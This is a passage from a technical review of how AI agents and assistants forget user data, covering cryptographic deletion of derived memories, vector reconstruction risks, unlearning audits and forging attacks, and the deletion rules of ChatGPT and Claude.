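5. Without that number, nobody can compute the key of the summary or the fact. Without the summary's key, nobody can compute the key of the profile entry.

Step 4 has to remove one number from S without affecting the others. S begins as a single secret number at the top of a tree. Hashing it together with a 0 or a 1 gives the two numbers below it, and repeating this for 32 levels gives one number for every possible tag. Anyone who has a number can compute all the numbers below it, but not those above it. To remove a tag's number, the software discards every number on the path down to it and keeps the numbers that branch off that path.

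To forget tag 101 in a tree with three levels, the software discards the top number and the numbers at 1, 10 and 101. It keeps the numbers at 0, 11 and 100, which are enough to compute the other seven tags. In the full tree, each request adds at most 32 numbers to S.

Each derived memory also has its own number, so a user can delete one wrong fact, and whatever the agent derived from it, while keeping the original message.

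The proof assumes that the attacker never saw S as it was before the request. A backup that includes an old copy of S would undo the deletion, because the old S opens the old files. Replacing a file can also leave its previous bytes on the disk, as SQLite's delete command does. The developer therefore has to keep S out of ordinary backups and should preferably store it in hardware built to hold keys. Linera leaves the lineage graph unencrypted, so an attacker can still learn that a deleted message existed and how many memories came from it.

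The encryption itself adds little delay. With a million stored items, a forget request took about 9 milliseconds. Search took 326 milliseconds because the test version scans every vector, and Ameur and colleagues expect a proper index to shorten this.

### What a thief could still read

In their largest test, Ameur and colleagues inserted 71 secrets into LoCoMo, a set of ten very long conversations, and used the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 to write the memory. After the system forgot the messages containing the secrets, a simulated attacker took every file and all the current keys.

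With ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. With a separate key for each item, the attacker still recovered 67, because destroying a message's key doesn't affect the memories written from it. With Linera and the sound rule, the attacker recovered none.

The count of 67 favors the attacker, because a surviving memory counts even if it only mentions the topic. But for 60 of the secrets, the exact code or name was readable in something the model had written. The smaller model had copied only 14 of 35 secrets exactly. Three models are too few to show a trend, but a model that takes more accurate notes can evidently leave more behind when a user deletes only the message.

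Ameur and colleagues also tested the memory layer mem0 with six messages that contained three secrets. They searched for each topic and deleted every match. Afterwards, no live memory mentioned a secret, but all three were still in the database files. Mem0 advises developers to test deletion by confirming that retrieval returns no memories for the user, but a search for these secrets would have found nothing even though the files still contained them.

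### Deleted vectors

The vectors used for searching need the same treatment as the text, because the text can be reconstructed from them. Companies often compress these vectors to save space, but Chakraborttii and colleagues found that this offers little protection. Text reconstructed from vectors with 8-bit compression was 93% as similar to the deleted text as text reconstructed from uncompressed vectors. With only one bit per number, it was still 59% as similar. Reconstruction takes about 31 milliseconds per vector, so one graphics processor could process a million in under nine hours.

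The recovered details might have come from similar records still in the database. To test this, the researchers picked 50 deleted records with names and places that appeared nowhere else, and recovered at least one such detail from 9 of them. Recovery also depended on the guessing model, which had failed on intensive-care notes. After training on medical text, its reconstructions of the notes were slightly closer to the originals than those of Wikipedia articles had been.

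The researchers matched 99% of deleted face vectors to the right person by comparing them with labelled photographs of the same people that were still in the database. This shows that the deleted vectors were intact, but a thief without such photographs couldn't have identified people this way.

A marked vector also still affects searches, because they pass through it on the way to other records. In one test, properly removing the vectors changed 95% of the result lists. But all the test searches were right next to deleted records, so most ordinary searches would change much less.

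Rebuilding the index removes the old vectors from the current file but not from earlier copies. Encrypting the vectors and destroying the key makes them unreadable in those copies too. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, compared with 2.25 seconds for a rebuild. But the encrypted vectors stay in the index as noise, which lowered the share of correct results in the top ten to 90.4%, so the index still needs an occasional rebuild.

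This protects the vector of the deleted record but not the vectors of memories derived from it. In the test with 35 secrets, Ameur and colleagues used those remaining vectors to pick out the true secret from 99 decoys in 8 cases. Linera instead encrypts vectors in groups of up to 64, under a key that depends on every member. When the user deletes one member, the software decrypts the group, destroys that member's key, and saves the group again without that member or anything derived from it. Destroying the key also makes old copies of the group unreadable.

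### The fan-in law

The sound rule deletes many memories that never contained the secret. How many depends on *fan-in*, the number of source records behind a derived memory, including those it inherited through older memories. If users delete a random share p of all messages, a memory with fan-in f survives only if none of its f sources is among them:

probability of surviving = (1 − p)^f

Ameur and colleagues compared two memory writers. The first processed a whole session at a time, with the three most similar earlier memories in its context. Those memories had sources of their own, so the average fan-in was 181.5. The second extracted facts from windows of four messages, with no earlier memories in its context, and its average fan-in was 3.8.

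When users delete 1% of messages, the formula gives a loss of 1 − 0.99^3.8, or 3.8%, for the four-message writer, which matches the measured loss. For the session writer, the formula with the average fan-in gives 1 − 0.99^181.5, or 84%, but the measured loss was 73.0%.

The formula is still right, but it applies to each memory separately. Take two memories with fan-ins of 3 and 360, which average 181.5. The first has a 97% chance of surviving and the second a 3% chance, so the expected loss is 50%, not the 84% that the formula gives for the average fan-in. As fan-in rises, the chance of survival falls steeply at first and then levels off near zero, so memories with a small fan-in raise the average more than those with a large one lower it. Calculating each memory's chance of survival and then averaging the results gives a predicted loss of 77.2%. The remaining gap may be chance, because the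 measurement used only three random selections and memories that share sources tend to disappear together. In the four-message windows, fan-in hardly varies, so using the average makes almost no difference.

The 73% loss came from deleting 1% of the messages, or about six in a conversation of 600. In the test with the smaller model, deleting a single message also removed, on average, 58.2 of the roughly 190 memories derived from its conversation.

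Real requests would probably do less damage than random ones, because people often delete neighbouring messages, such as a whole session, which have many descendants in common. But the share p adds up over the life of the memory, so an agent that never replaces what it loses will gradually run out of old memories.

### Two ways to lose less

*Rewriting* restores much of what deletion removes. For each session that lost memories, the same model writes new ones from the messages and memories that survive. The new memories aren't derived from anything deleted, so the guarantee still holds. Zhao and colleagues rebuild memories in a similar way when repairing wrong ones.

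The other remedy is to *write memories from small contexts*, so that each message affects only a few of them. The table compares the two writers on questions whose evidence survived the deletion. The score is F1, AUBench's measure of shared words, as a percentage.

| | Whole sessions | Four-message windows |
|---|---|---|
| Derived memories lost, 1% of messages deleted | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Derived memories lost, 10% deleted | 99.6% | 32.7% |
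| Score before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Score after deleting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| The same, after rewriting | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Score after deleting 10% | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| The same, after rewriting | 27.3 | 31.9 |

Rewriting brought both writers back to about their original scores. After the 1% deletion, rewriting involved 169 of the 272 sessions for one writer and took 19 minutes on one graphics processor, while the other writer had to redo only 57 short windows. Answers were also better with the short windows before any deletion. Ameur and colleagues suggest that a small model leaves out less when it has less to summarize.

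With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, two- and four-message windows scored about the same, and larger ones did worse. Smaller windows required more model calls, with 214 for four-message windows and 38 for whole sessions. Smaller windows also led the model to copy secrets word for word more often, so a developer who uses them without deleting derived memories may make leaks more likely.

These scores measure how well an agent answers questions about past conversations, a task that suits small windows. A writer that sees four messages at a time can't detect that a new address replaces one from last month, or work out a procedure from many runs of a task. A later step has to combine the facts, and whatever it writes will depend on more messages. A procedure based on 50 messages has a 61% chance of surviving when users delete 1% of messages. Developers could accept this risk for procedures and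 still write personal facts from small windows.

Like replay, rewriting works only if the original messages still exist. The software also has to record the agent's replies as derived memories. If it recorded the reply "I've saved your code, 74200" as a new source, that reply would survive the deletion, and rewriting would bring the code back.

Keeping the raw messages searchable also reduces the loss. In the test with the smaller model, when the agent could search only derived memories, a search found the right session for 63.2% of questions, and deleting 1% of messages lowered that share to 18.9%. When the agent could also search the messages themselves, the share fell only from 79.5% to 70.2%.

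By default, Mem0 lacks these precautions and shows the model the last ten messages each time it extracts facts. When Ameur and colleagues added Linera to this setup and repeated the test with 60 messages, forgetting the messages that contained secrets left only 3 of 130 memories.

### Comparison with replay and layered deletion

Execution-state replay, the method by Yao and colleagues, in effect rewrites everything that came after the unwanted message, including plans and caches.

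Their tests help explain why it is hard to do less. Deleting the message's descendants without replaying anything stopped the leaks, but the agent then lacked summaries and plans that it would have had even without the message, so its actions differed from those of an agent that had never seen it. Removing only the message's own part of the cache was worse. The information still leaked in up to 93% of episodes, because the model had computed the later parts of the cache with the message in its context. The agent's actions also differed more from those of an agent that had never seen the message than if nothing had been deleted.

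Replay recomputed an average of 133 tokens per session, compared with 1,235 for a complete restart, a 9.3-fold reduction. Most of this reduction comes from ordinary caching, since a restart that reused the unchanged beginning of the session recomputed only 202 tokens. The rest requires knowing which later steps didn't depend on the message. In these tests, half of them didn't, and the software was told which ones, but a real agent that follows the sound rule doesn't have this information. When every later step depended on the message, replay recomputed as many tokens as the cached restart.

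The sessions were also short, with 12 turns after the message. If Alice asks the agent in March to forget something from January, replay has to repeat two months of work, while rewriting repeats only the memory writing for the affected sessions. Replay therefore suits a session that is still running, and Linera suits memory built up over months. However, Linera doesn't clear the message from a running model's cache, and replay doesn't erase old files from a disk.

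A third approach deletes entries in each layer of memory and assumes that the storage has removed them. Ameur and colleagues describe ForgetAgent (2026) as a system that works this way and issues a receipt for each deletion. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, a guide for developers from October 2026, likewise says that a forget operation should remove the record from the index, delete it, extend the deletion to derived items and verify the result. This approach is simpler than managing keys, and may be enough if nobody is likely to steal the disk. It still needs complete lineage records to find the derived items, and it can't delete data from a backup that the operator can't rewrite.

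None of these methods removes independent messages that imply the secret, the problem that Zhang and colleagues measured in MemCut.

### Keeping users' data out of the weights

Lineage records don't help once a developer has trained a shared model on many users' conversations, because no part of the weights corresponds to a single message. The alternative is to keep user data out of the weights. An agent with fixed weights and a text memory already works this way, but it can learn only what it can write down and find again.

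Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, allow some training but keep its results separate for each user. Everyone shares a fixed base model and four adapters trained on general subjects, such as security and programming. Each user also has a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes that contains:

- preferences about which of the shared adapters to use
- vectors that the software adds to the model's activations to change its style
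- a very small personal adapter

Training the personal adapter never changes the shared parts, so deleting the folder removes everything the system learned from that user.

Schneider and colleagues checked this by comparing the model's output without the folder to a stored baseline that also had no user data. The outputs were close enough to pass in 82% of cases with one model and 89% with another. Both sides of the comparison used the same weights without the folder, so the failures were presumably due to random variation between outputs, not surviving user data. A stricter threshold lowered the pass rate to between 17% and 24%, and a looser one raised it to between 97% and 99%. The test adds little to the case for the deletion, which rests on the design.

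Schneider and colleagues say that the need to delete limits how deeply the system can personalize, and they deliberately kept the personal adapter small. They didn't measure how much better a larger adapter would be, and they used only four invented users with quite different interests. Keeping what the system learns from each user separate also stops users from benefiting from each other's experience. If Alice teaches her coding agent to avoid a common mistake, Bob's agent won't learn to avoid it. Schneider and colleagues suggest passing on broad patterns by updating the shared adapters with differential privacy, but they haven't tested this.

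Deleting a folder works well when Alice closes her account, but if she wants to remove only one message, the developer has to retrain her personal adapter on her other data. This takes far less compute than retraining a shared model, but the developer has to keep that data.

Some image models apply the same idea to individual examples. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) stores what is specific to each image outside the weights and removes it by deleting a key. The models in *Designing to Forget* (2026) use their training examples for every prediction, so developers can remove an example by no longer supplying it. After removal, their results closely resembled those of a retrained model. Neither method has been shown to work for an agent's conversations.

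Developers also need to check that the shared part is independent of user data. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) warns that blocking training updates from the data isn't enough, because the data can affect a model's weights in other ways. For example, a team might use customers' conversations to decide when to stop training the shared adapters. The finished adapters would then depend on those conversations, even though no training update came from them.

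## How forgetting is verified

After a deletion, the operator, the user and an outside auditor can check different things. The operator can open the stores, rerun the agent and retrain the model. A user can usually only look at the app's memory page and ask the agent questions. An auditor has whatever access the operator grants, and the operator may lie. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes a company that controls the training data, can alter the logs and can fine-tune the final model to pass the test.

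| Check | Who can run it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a system that never had the data | The operator, or an auditor who can rerun the system | Differences that the test questions don't bring out |
| Membership inference | Anyone who can see the model's probabilities, but calibration takes many training runs | Influence too weak for the test to detect |
| Planted canaries | A user, for their own canaries | Whether the company treats real data the same way |
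| Inspection of stores | The operator, or an auditor with full access | Paraphrases, and copies in places nobody listed |
| Receipts and logs | Anyone who receives them | Whether the company did what they record |
| Cryptographic or hardware proofs | Anyone, if the company built its system to produce them | Other copies of the data or of the old model |

### Comparison with a reference

The most direct check compares the system with one that never had the data. Users can't do this for a trained model because they have no retrained model to compare it with, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) says that definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit, and proposes testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent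 of the removed information.

The result of a test can depend on what the edited memory is compared with. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) describes software that edits the numerical memory the model Gemma 3 computes from a conversation. The software records which entries came from each exchange. When a user deletes an exchange, it drops those entries and recalculates how much weight the others get. On 32 test questions, the result matched an independent recalculation almost perfectly, with a KL divergence of at most 6.48 × 10⁻¹¹ against a limit of 10⁻⁶.

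The model had computed later entries with the deleted exchange in its context, so an attack run separately on each record could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the record. The operator's check correctly showed that the software had made the intended edit, but it couldn't show that the edit had removed all of the exchange's influence.

### Membership inference

Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, and membership inference uses this to guess whether a record was among them. A strong version trains many models, some with the record and some without. For each model, the tester converts the probability p of the right answer into a score:

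s = log(p / (1 − p))

The tester then fits one bell curve to the scores of models trained with the record and another to the scores of models trained without it, and compares how likely the score of the model under test is under each curve. Suppose the curves centre on 3 and 1 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the model under test gives the right answer a probability of 90%, it scores 2.2. That score is about 1.5 times as likely if the record was in the training data, which is weak evidence that it was.

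False positives are the main problem. A model can assign high confidence to a record it wasn't trained on because the record resembles others or repeats a common phrase. If a test flags 5% of records the model wasn't trained on, it will flag about 50 of 1,000 records even after perfect removal. A user whose record is flagged can't conclude that the company failed to remove it, and can't measure the false-positive rate without models known to lack the record.

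Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, control for this by repeating the whole process:

1. Divide some of the data into batches and put a random half of them in the training set.
2. Train a model, then use the unlearning method to remove those batches.
3. Guess from the resulting model which batches it had learned.
4. Repeat, and convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε, the number that limits how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one.

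After perfect unlearning, the guesses are right half the time on average. The bound on ε holds with 95% confidence. A guarantee with an ε of 5 is already almost worthless, and on a collection of small images, gradient ascent and plain fine-tuning on the retained data had bounds of about 80 to 86. A method with a proof for convex losses had a bound of 142.5 on a deep network, where the proof doesn't apply. On Shakespeare's plays, the bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17, so a method can do well on one dataset and very badly on another.

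The audit's lower bounds were close to zero for methods whose proofs did apply, but a low bound doesn't prove that unlearning worked. For one of these methods, the bound stayed near zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues loosened the method's guarantee to ε = 100,000, which guarantees nothing. Either the method works far better than its proof guarantees, or the audit is too weak to find the problem. In a simpler version of the audit, ten runs without a wrong guess would still give a lower bound of zero, because a result from so few runs could be luck.

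This kind of audit is suitable for testing a method before a company adopts it. It takes at least 60 rounds of training and unlearning, and the auditor chooses the data, so Alice can't use it to check whether the company handled her request properly. Giving outsiders access to the model before and after a deletion is also risky. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that used the two versions to reconstruct the deleted data.

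### Canaries, stores and receipts

In *backdoor verification*, a user contributes images with a hidden pattern and a false label, so that the trained model gives the false label whenever the pattern appears. The user then asks for deletion and checks whether the pattern still triggers that label. *TruVRF* (2024) notes that this check becomes less accurate when the company uses software that defends against backdoors. The pattern may then stop working even though the company has kept the data.

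Graßhoff and colleagues describe canary tests as the most mature way to find out what a language model has memorized, but the results depend on how testers word the canaries and prompts. Testers also need control over the training data, which a company using someone else's model lacks. The tests measure the model's general tendency to leak, so testers may learn little from them about one person's data.

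Canaries are easier to use with an agent's text memory, because any user can tell an agent a made-up code, delete it and ask for it later. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five commercial agents, tests deletion from the outside. The testers delete the chat history and saved memories with the user controls, wait 48 hours, look at the visible memory page, and ask general and specific questions. This can reveal what an agent still discloses, but the company could still store data that the agent doesn't disclose.

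Finding stored copies requires opening the files, because a copy can remain on disk after the agent has stopped revealing it, as the deleted secrets did in mem0's database. Inspection only covers the places on the operator's list, and many developers will have to build the necessary records themselves. Wang and colleagues found in *Agentic Unlearning* that agent memory systems generally lack auditable deletion, and that mem0 leaves it to the application to keep deletions and audit records consistent. *Always-On Agents* argues that the goal should be to limit what anyone can recover after a deletion, since removing a record doesn't guarantee such a limit.

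A deletion receipt is weaker evidence than an inspection. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that an acknowledgement from another system may mean only that the system received the request. A signed receipt does at least stop a company from later denying that it claimed to have carried out the deletion.

### Why the weights can't prove it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither a model's final weights nor its training log can prove that a company unlearned something. Training logs seem more convincing than receipts because an auditor can repeat the recorded steps, but on this argument they are still not proof.

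Their argument starts from a single training step, which uses a small batch of records:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the batch

The change a training step makes to a model's weights depends only on the average gradient of the records in the batch. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch contains Alice's record, with a gradient of 3, and another record with a gradient of 1, for an average of 2. Two other people's records with gradients of 2.5 and 1.5 also average 2, so training on them changes the weight by the same amount.

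If the company can find such a substitute for every batch that contained Alice's record, its current model could also have come from training without it. Under a definition based only on the weights, the company has already unlearned her record without changing anything. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

A log contains the weights at each training step and the batch used to compute the next weights. The auditor repeats the steps and allows small errors, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. This check was a reasonable defence against thieves, who have only the finished model and would need to invent its whole training history. But the company has the real log, and could fake one without Alice's record by replacing only the batches that contained it.

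The researchers tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They drew many random batches without the deleted image and kept the one whose training step came closest to the original. With 1,000 images per batch, the error was about one in a million. They tested only individual steps, so the experiment doesn't show that a company could forge the history of a large language model. They concluded that when a company claims to have unlearned data, auditors can check only whether it followed a particular procedure.

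Zhang and colleagues showed that even an audit that allows no error can be fooled. In their attack, the company retrains without Alice's record, but replaces it in each batch that originally contained it with the most similar remaining record of the same class. Every step can be reproduced exactly, and the method also passes backdoor checks. The attack depends on the company being able to choose the batches, so it would not work if each step used the whole dataset.

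This attack is probably less of a concern for Alice's door code than for the general influence of her data, because retraining on someone else's door code won't teach the model 74200. The information that remains in the model is mostly what her record had in common with its substitute.

### Replies, and proofs of the procedure

Later researchers have argued that forging is harder than it looks. Baluta and colleagues, cited in *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025), found exact forgery unrealistic because rounding errors grow during training. Suliman and colleagues found that forged batches usually cause larger errors than ordinary randomness does, so an auditor could detect them.

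Dixit and colleagues also calculated how rare suitable substitutes are. If a record consists of d numbers and its gradient has to match the original within a tolerance t, the share of possible records that qualify shrinks roughly in proportion to

t^((d − r)/2)

where r is, loosely, the number of directions in which changing the record hardly affects the gradient. With d = 12, r = 2 and t = 0.01, this is 10⁻¹⁰. A forger would therefore need very unusual records, which an auditor with access to the batches could look for. But the calculation describes records drawn by chance, and a forger can search for them. A near-copy of the deleted record would also work without looking unusual, and large datasets often contain near-copies.

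Another response is to make the company prove that it followed the procedure. Earlier systems ran the retraining in a sealed part of a processor or attached a cryptographic proof to it. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these systems confirm the calculations but still let the company choose convenient batches.

One system uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company that trained the model first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes its dataset without disclosing it. To remove a record, the company sets a hidden bit that excludes the record from every calculation, retrains, and proves that the new model came from the remaining data. It selects the training batches with a random function that it can't manipulate and others can verify. The company must also prove how closely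 the model updates from other records resemble those from the deleted one, so that the verifier can flag near-copies.

This answers the forging argument better than a log does, but it requires full retraining, which is too expensive for most large language models even without the proof. *ZK-APEX* (2025) instead offers proofs for approximate unlearning of personalized models. Such a proof can show that the company ran the method, but not that the method removed the data.

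No proof can show that the company hasn't kept the old model or a second copy of the data somewhere else.

### What zero recoveries mean

Most practical tests count how often a tester recovers deleted information, and the best possible result is zero. But zero recoveries don't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no recoveries in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

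p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 200 tests recover no deleted information, the 95% upper limit on the recovery rate is 1.5%. A company that handled a million deletions could therefore have up to 15,000 failures and still be consistent with this result. The limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of tests without a recovery. Fifty such tests give a limit of about 6%, and lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests.

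The tests also have to be independent. Asking one agent about the same secret in 200 ways is closer to one test than to 200. If a tester plants 200 secrets with the same sentence, a summarizer may keep or drop nearly all of them together, which makes the real uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of secrets and questions in the test. A score of zero can come from a broken test, as Saleh and colleagues found with their scoring program. Testers can catch this by running the same test on an agent that still has the secret. If that agent also scores zero, a zero on this test is not evidence that a secret was deleted.

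### Six kinds of evidence and two ratios

Since no single test is enough, the survey by Xu and colleagues sorts the evidence for a deletion into six dimensions:

- *Efficacy*: how much influence the deleted information still has
- *Specificity*: whether unrelated information and behaviour stayed the same
- *Utility*: whether the system still does its job
- *Robustness*: whether the deletion withstands attempts to recover the information
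- *Persistence*: whether the information stays gone after later changes
- *Completeness*: whether the tests covered every place and route that the request includes

The tester sets limits for the first three in advance, and the system has to meet them on every path, under every tested kind of attack and at every planned time. A *path* is a route by which the information could be revealed, reconstructed or acted on. Two ratios describe how much of this the tester has covered:

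test coverage = weight of the paths tested / weight of all paths

pass coverage = weight of the paths tested and passed / weight of all paths

Suppose Alice's door code could return by five paths, each with a weight of 1:

| Path | Tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the notes | Yes | Yes |
| Searching the vector index | Yes | Yes |
| Reusing a cached reply | Yes | No |
| Running a scheduled plan | Yes | Yes |
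| Restoring last night's backup | No | Unknown |

Test coverage is 80% and pass coverage is 60%. If the operator clears the cache and the test then passes, pass coverage also rises to 80%. The operator can then say that the code didn't return through the four tested paths, but not that it is gone from the whole system. Taking the backup off the list would raise both ratios to 100% without making Alice any safer, so the survey doesn't allow it.

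The ratios are easy to manipulate. If the operator divided the notes into six paths, nine of the ten paths would pass, raising coverage to 90%. If the operator instead gave the backup a weight of 6 because it holds so much, coverage would fall to 40%. Neither figure is the probability that the code is gone, and neither includes paths that nobody thought of. The ratios are therefore most useful alongside the list, where Alice can see that the backup is the problem.

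### Testing again after updates

A deletion that passes every test can still fail later. A background job may rewrite a summary from an old log, or an offline copy of the memory may reconnect and restore the deleted entry. New training can also bring back knowledge that unlearning only suppressed.

An entry that has no effect now can start to affect answers later. *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (Ramesh, 2026) examines a memory that gives each entry a weight. In one example with three entries, one had a weight of zero, and removing it changed the output by less than a hundred-millionth. When a very different fourth entry arrived and the software recalculated the weights, the inactive entry's weight rose to 0.033. If an operator left a deleted entry in storage because it had no effect, it could therefore influence answers after the next message.

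In their survey, Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after events such as fine-tuning, further deletions, rebuilding an index or reconnecting a copy. If the code reappears after Alice has told it to the agent again, that isn't a failure. Testers who retrain or compress a model to look for hidden knowledge should use a separate copy, and should retrain or compress the reference model in the same way. Otherwise, they may mistake an effect of the retraining or compression for surviving knowledge.

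Few researchers test whether a deletion lasts or whether it is complete. Of the nine studies the survey compares in detail, three partly tested whether the deletion lasted, and the other six didn't test it. Two partly tested whether it was complete, and the other seven had no qualifying test.

Retesting for a real secret is also a problem because the tester has to know what to look for, and keeping Alice's code would defeat the deletion. The operator can keep a keyed fingerprint of the code instead, but this catches only exact matches. To test for more than exact matches, the operator can plant made-up secrets, delete them in the same way as users' data, and keep a list of them for as long as the system runs.

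## What deployed assistants do when users delete

Users of an ordinary assistant can run few of these tests. They have a delete button, a settings page and whatever the company has published about these controls. Help pages set out the most that a user can expect from a deletion, but they can't prove that it worked.

Information about deletion can be hard to find. In the WebWire press release *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, the research institute Mila and the software maker Mozilla complain that providers scatter it across privacy policies, technical documents and promotional pages. OpenAI, for example, has separate pages for memory, stored chats, temporary chats and its coding agent. Mila and Mozilla have published a standard form on which developers can state what a memory system stores and what users can delete from it, but filling it in is voluntary.

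### Deleting a chat

Suppose Alice told ChatGPT her door code and now deletes the chat. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the chat disappears from her account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep it longer for security or legal reasons, such as a court order to preserve chats. The 30-day limit also doesn't apply if OpenAI has already "de-identified and disassociated" the chat from her account, and the page gives no time limit for keeping such chats. Removing Alice's name would protect her less if the chat also mentioned her street.

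ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat doesn't automatically delete a memory saved from it, so the code can stay in Alice's list of saved memories until she removes it there.

The headline of Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, gives a different figure. It says that a memory summary can survive for 30 days after the user deletes the chat behind it. OpenAI's memory page doesn't support this. It mentions 30 days in two other situations:

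- OpenAI may keep logs of a saved memory for up to 30 days after the user deletes that memory.
- If the user turns off the setting "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

Neither period starts when the user deletes a chat. The headline is too optimistic about saved memories, which have no expiry date. For the newer memory summary, which ChatGPT keeps updating, OpenAI says only that deletions can take time to take effect. The article describes these rules more accurately than its headline.

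When a user deletes a Claude chat, it disappears from their history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation*. But memory entries that Claude wrote from the chat stay until the user deletes them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

Claude's older memory system handled deleted chats better. It built one summary from the user's chats and updated it every 24 hours, so a deleted chat dropped out of the summary within a day. The new system, which replaced it for most users in 2026, saves separate topics during the conversation and keeps them after the user deletes the chat. Users can now read and delete topics one by one, but they have to remember to do so when they delete a chat.

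### Deleting a memory or turning memory off

Deleting only the memory doesn't work either. If Alice deletes the saved memory of her code but keeps the chat, ChatGPT can still draw on the chat when "Reference chat history" is on. Claude can also find the code by searching her old chats if she has a paid plan and hasn't turned that search off.

OpenAI therefore tells users to remove the information from every place it appears, including the memory summary, saved memories, archived chats, files and connected apps. Deleting the chats and files first is probably safest, because ChatGPT could otherwise write the code into its summary again. Alice can't rely on the summary to check that every copy is gone, because it leaves out some of what ChatGPT may use. A "Sources" list under some replies can help her find a copy she missed, though it may also be incomplete.

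One option next to the summary, "Don't mention this again", suppresses a subject. It makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but deletes nothing from the original source. This is adequate for an embarrassing hobby but not for a door code, because the code remains stored.

If Alice turns memory off in ChatGPT, her old chats stay, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she later turns it on again. Claude lets her either *pause* memory, which keeps all entries but stops Claude from using them or adding more, or *reset* it, which permanently deletes them all. Claude doesn't later add conversations from the paused period to its memory.

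The table summarizes the rules for personal accounts.

| What the user does | What goes | What stays, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat in ChatGPT | The chat, immediately from view and within 30 days from OpenAI's systems | Saved memories and saved files, until the user deletes them; de-identified chats and those under a legal or security exception, with no stated limit |
| Deletes a chat in Claude | The chat, immediately from view and within 30 days from back-end systems | Memory entries written from it, until the user deletes them |
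| Deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT | The memory | The chat it came from, until the user deletes it; logs of the memory, for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a memory topic in Claude | The topic | The chat it came from, until the user deletes it |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" in ChatGPT | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | Saved memories and the chats themselves, until the user deletes them |
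| Chooses "Delete and turn off memory" in ChatGPT | The remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats, until the user deletes them |
| Pauses memory in Claude | Nothing | All memory entries, until the user deletes them |
| Resets memory in Claude | All memory entries, including those for projects | Chats, until the user deletes them |
| Opts out of training in ChatGPT | Future chats, from training | Whatever earlier models learned, for as long as those models exist |

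If the owner of an organization's Claude account turns memory off, that immediately and permanently deletes everyone's memory entries. Anthropic doesn't log the changes members make to their own memories, so an auditor couldn't use the logs to confirm an employee's deletion.

Both companies also offer chats that never enter memory. OpenAI may keep ChatGPT's temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety reasons, but it doesn't train on them unless the user saves them as regular chats. Owners of workplace plans can still export Claude's incognito chats. Both kinds of chat have the same drawback as temporary learning in the scheme by Liu, Liu and Stone, because the user has to know before starting a conversation that she will want it forgotten.

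### Memories that nobody asked for

Users can only delete memories they know about, and they never requested most of the memories ChatGPT keeps. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 people who used their right under European law to get a copy of their ChatGPT data and then donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the participants. ChatGPT created 96% of these entries unprompted, and users had asked it to remember or forget something in the other 84 cases.

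The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". This would miss a request such as "from now on, call me Sam", so the true share of unprompted memories may be a little lower. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in four languages and allowed for misspellings, and over 95% of entries still came without a request.

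Dash and colleagues also looked at what the entries contained. They found personal data as European law defines it, such as a name, in 28%. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, calls this 28% "sensitive", but the legal category for sensitive data, which includes health and religion, covered only 7% of the entries. (The 38 people mentioned in the same article took part in a different study, on whether memory makes chatbots tell users what they want to hear.)

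Even 7% affects many people, since 54% of participants had at least one sensitive entry and 35% had one about their health. These shares apparently exclude the 15 people without memories. They are also rough, because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked.

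Unrequested memories may also be worded differently from what the user said. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. Someone who once asked about a bad week of forgetfulness might delete that chat and never think to look for an entry about a memory disorder. Both studies examined memories saved as separate entries, but ChatGPT's newer summary draws on many chats, which probably makes a single remark even harder to find.

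ChatGPT could make deletion easier, at least for the saved entries. Dash and colleagues traced each entry to the message that triggered it, using the link recorded in the exported chats. When Alice deletes a chat, OpenAI could use the same link to show her the memories that came from it and offer to delete them too.

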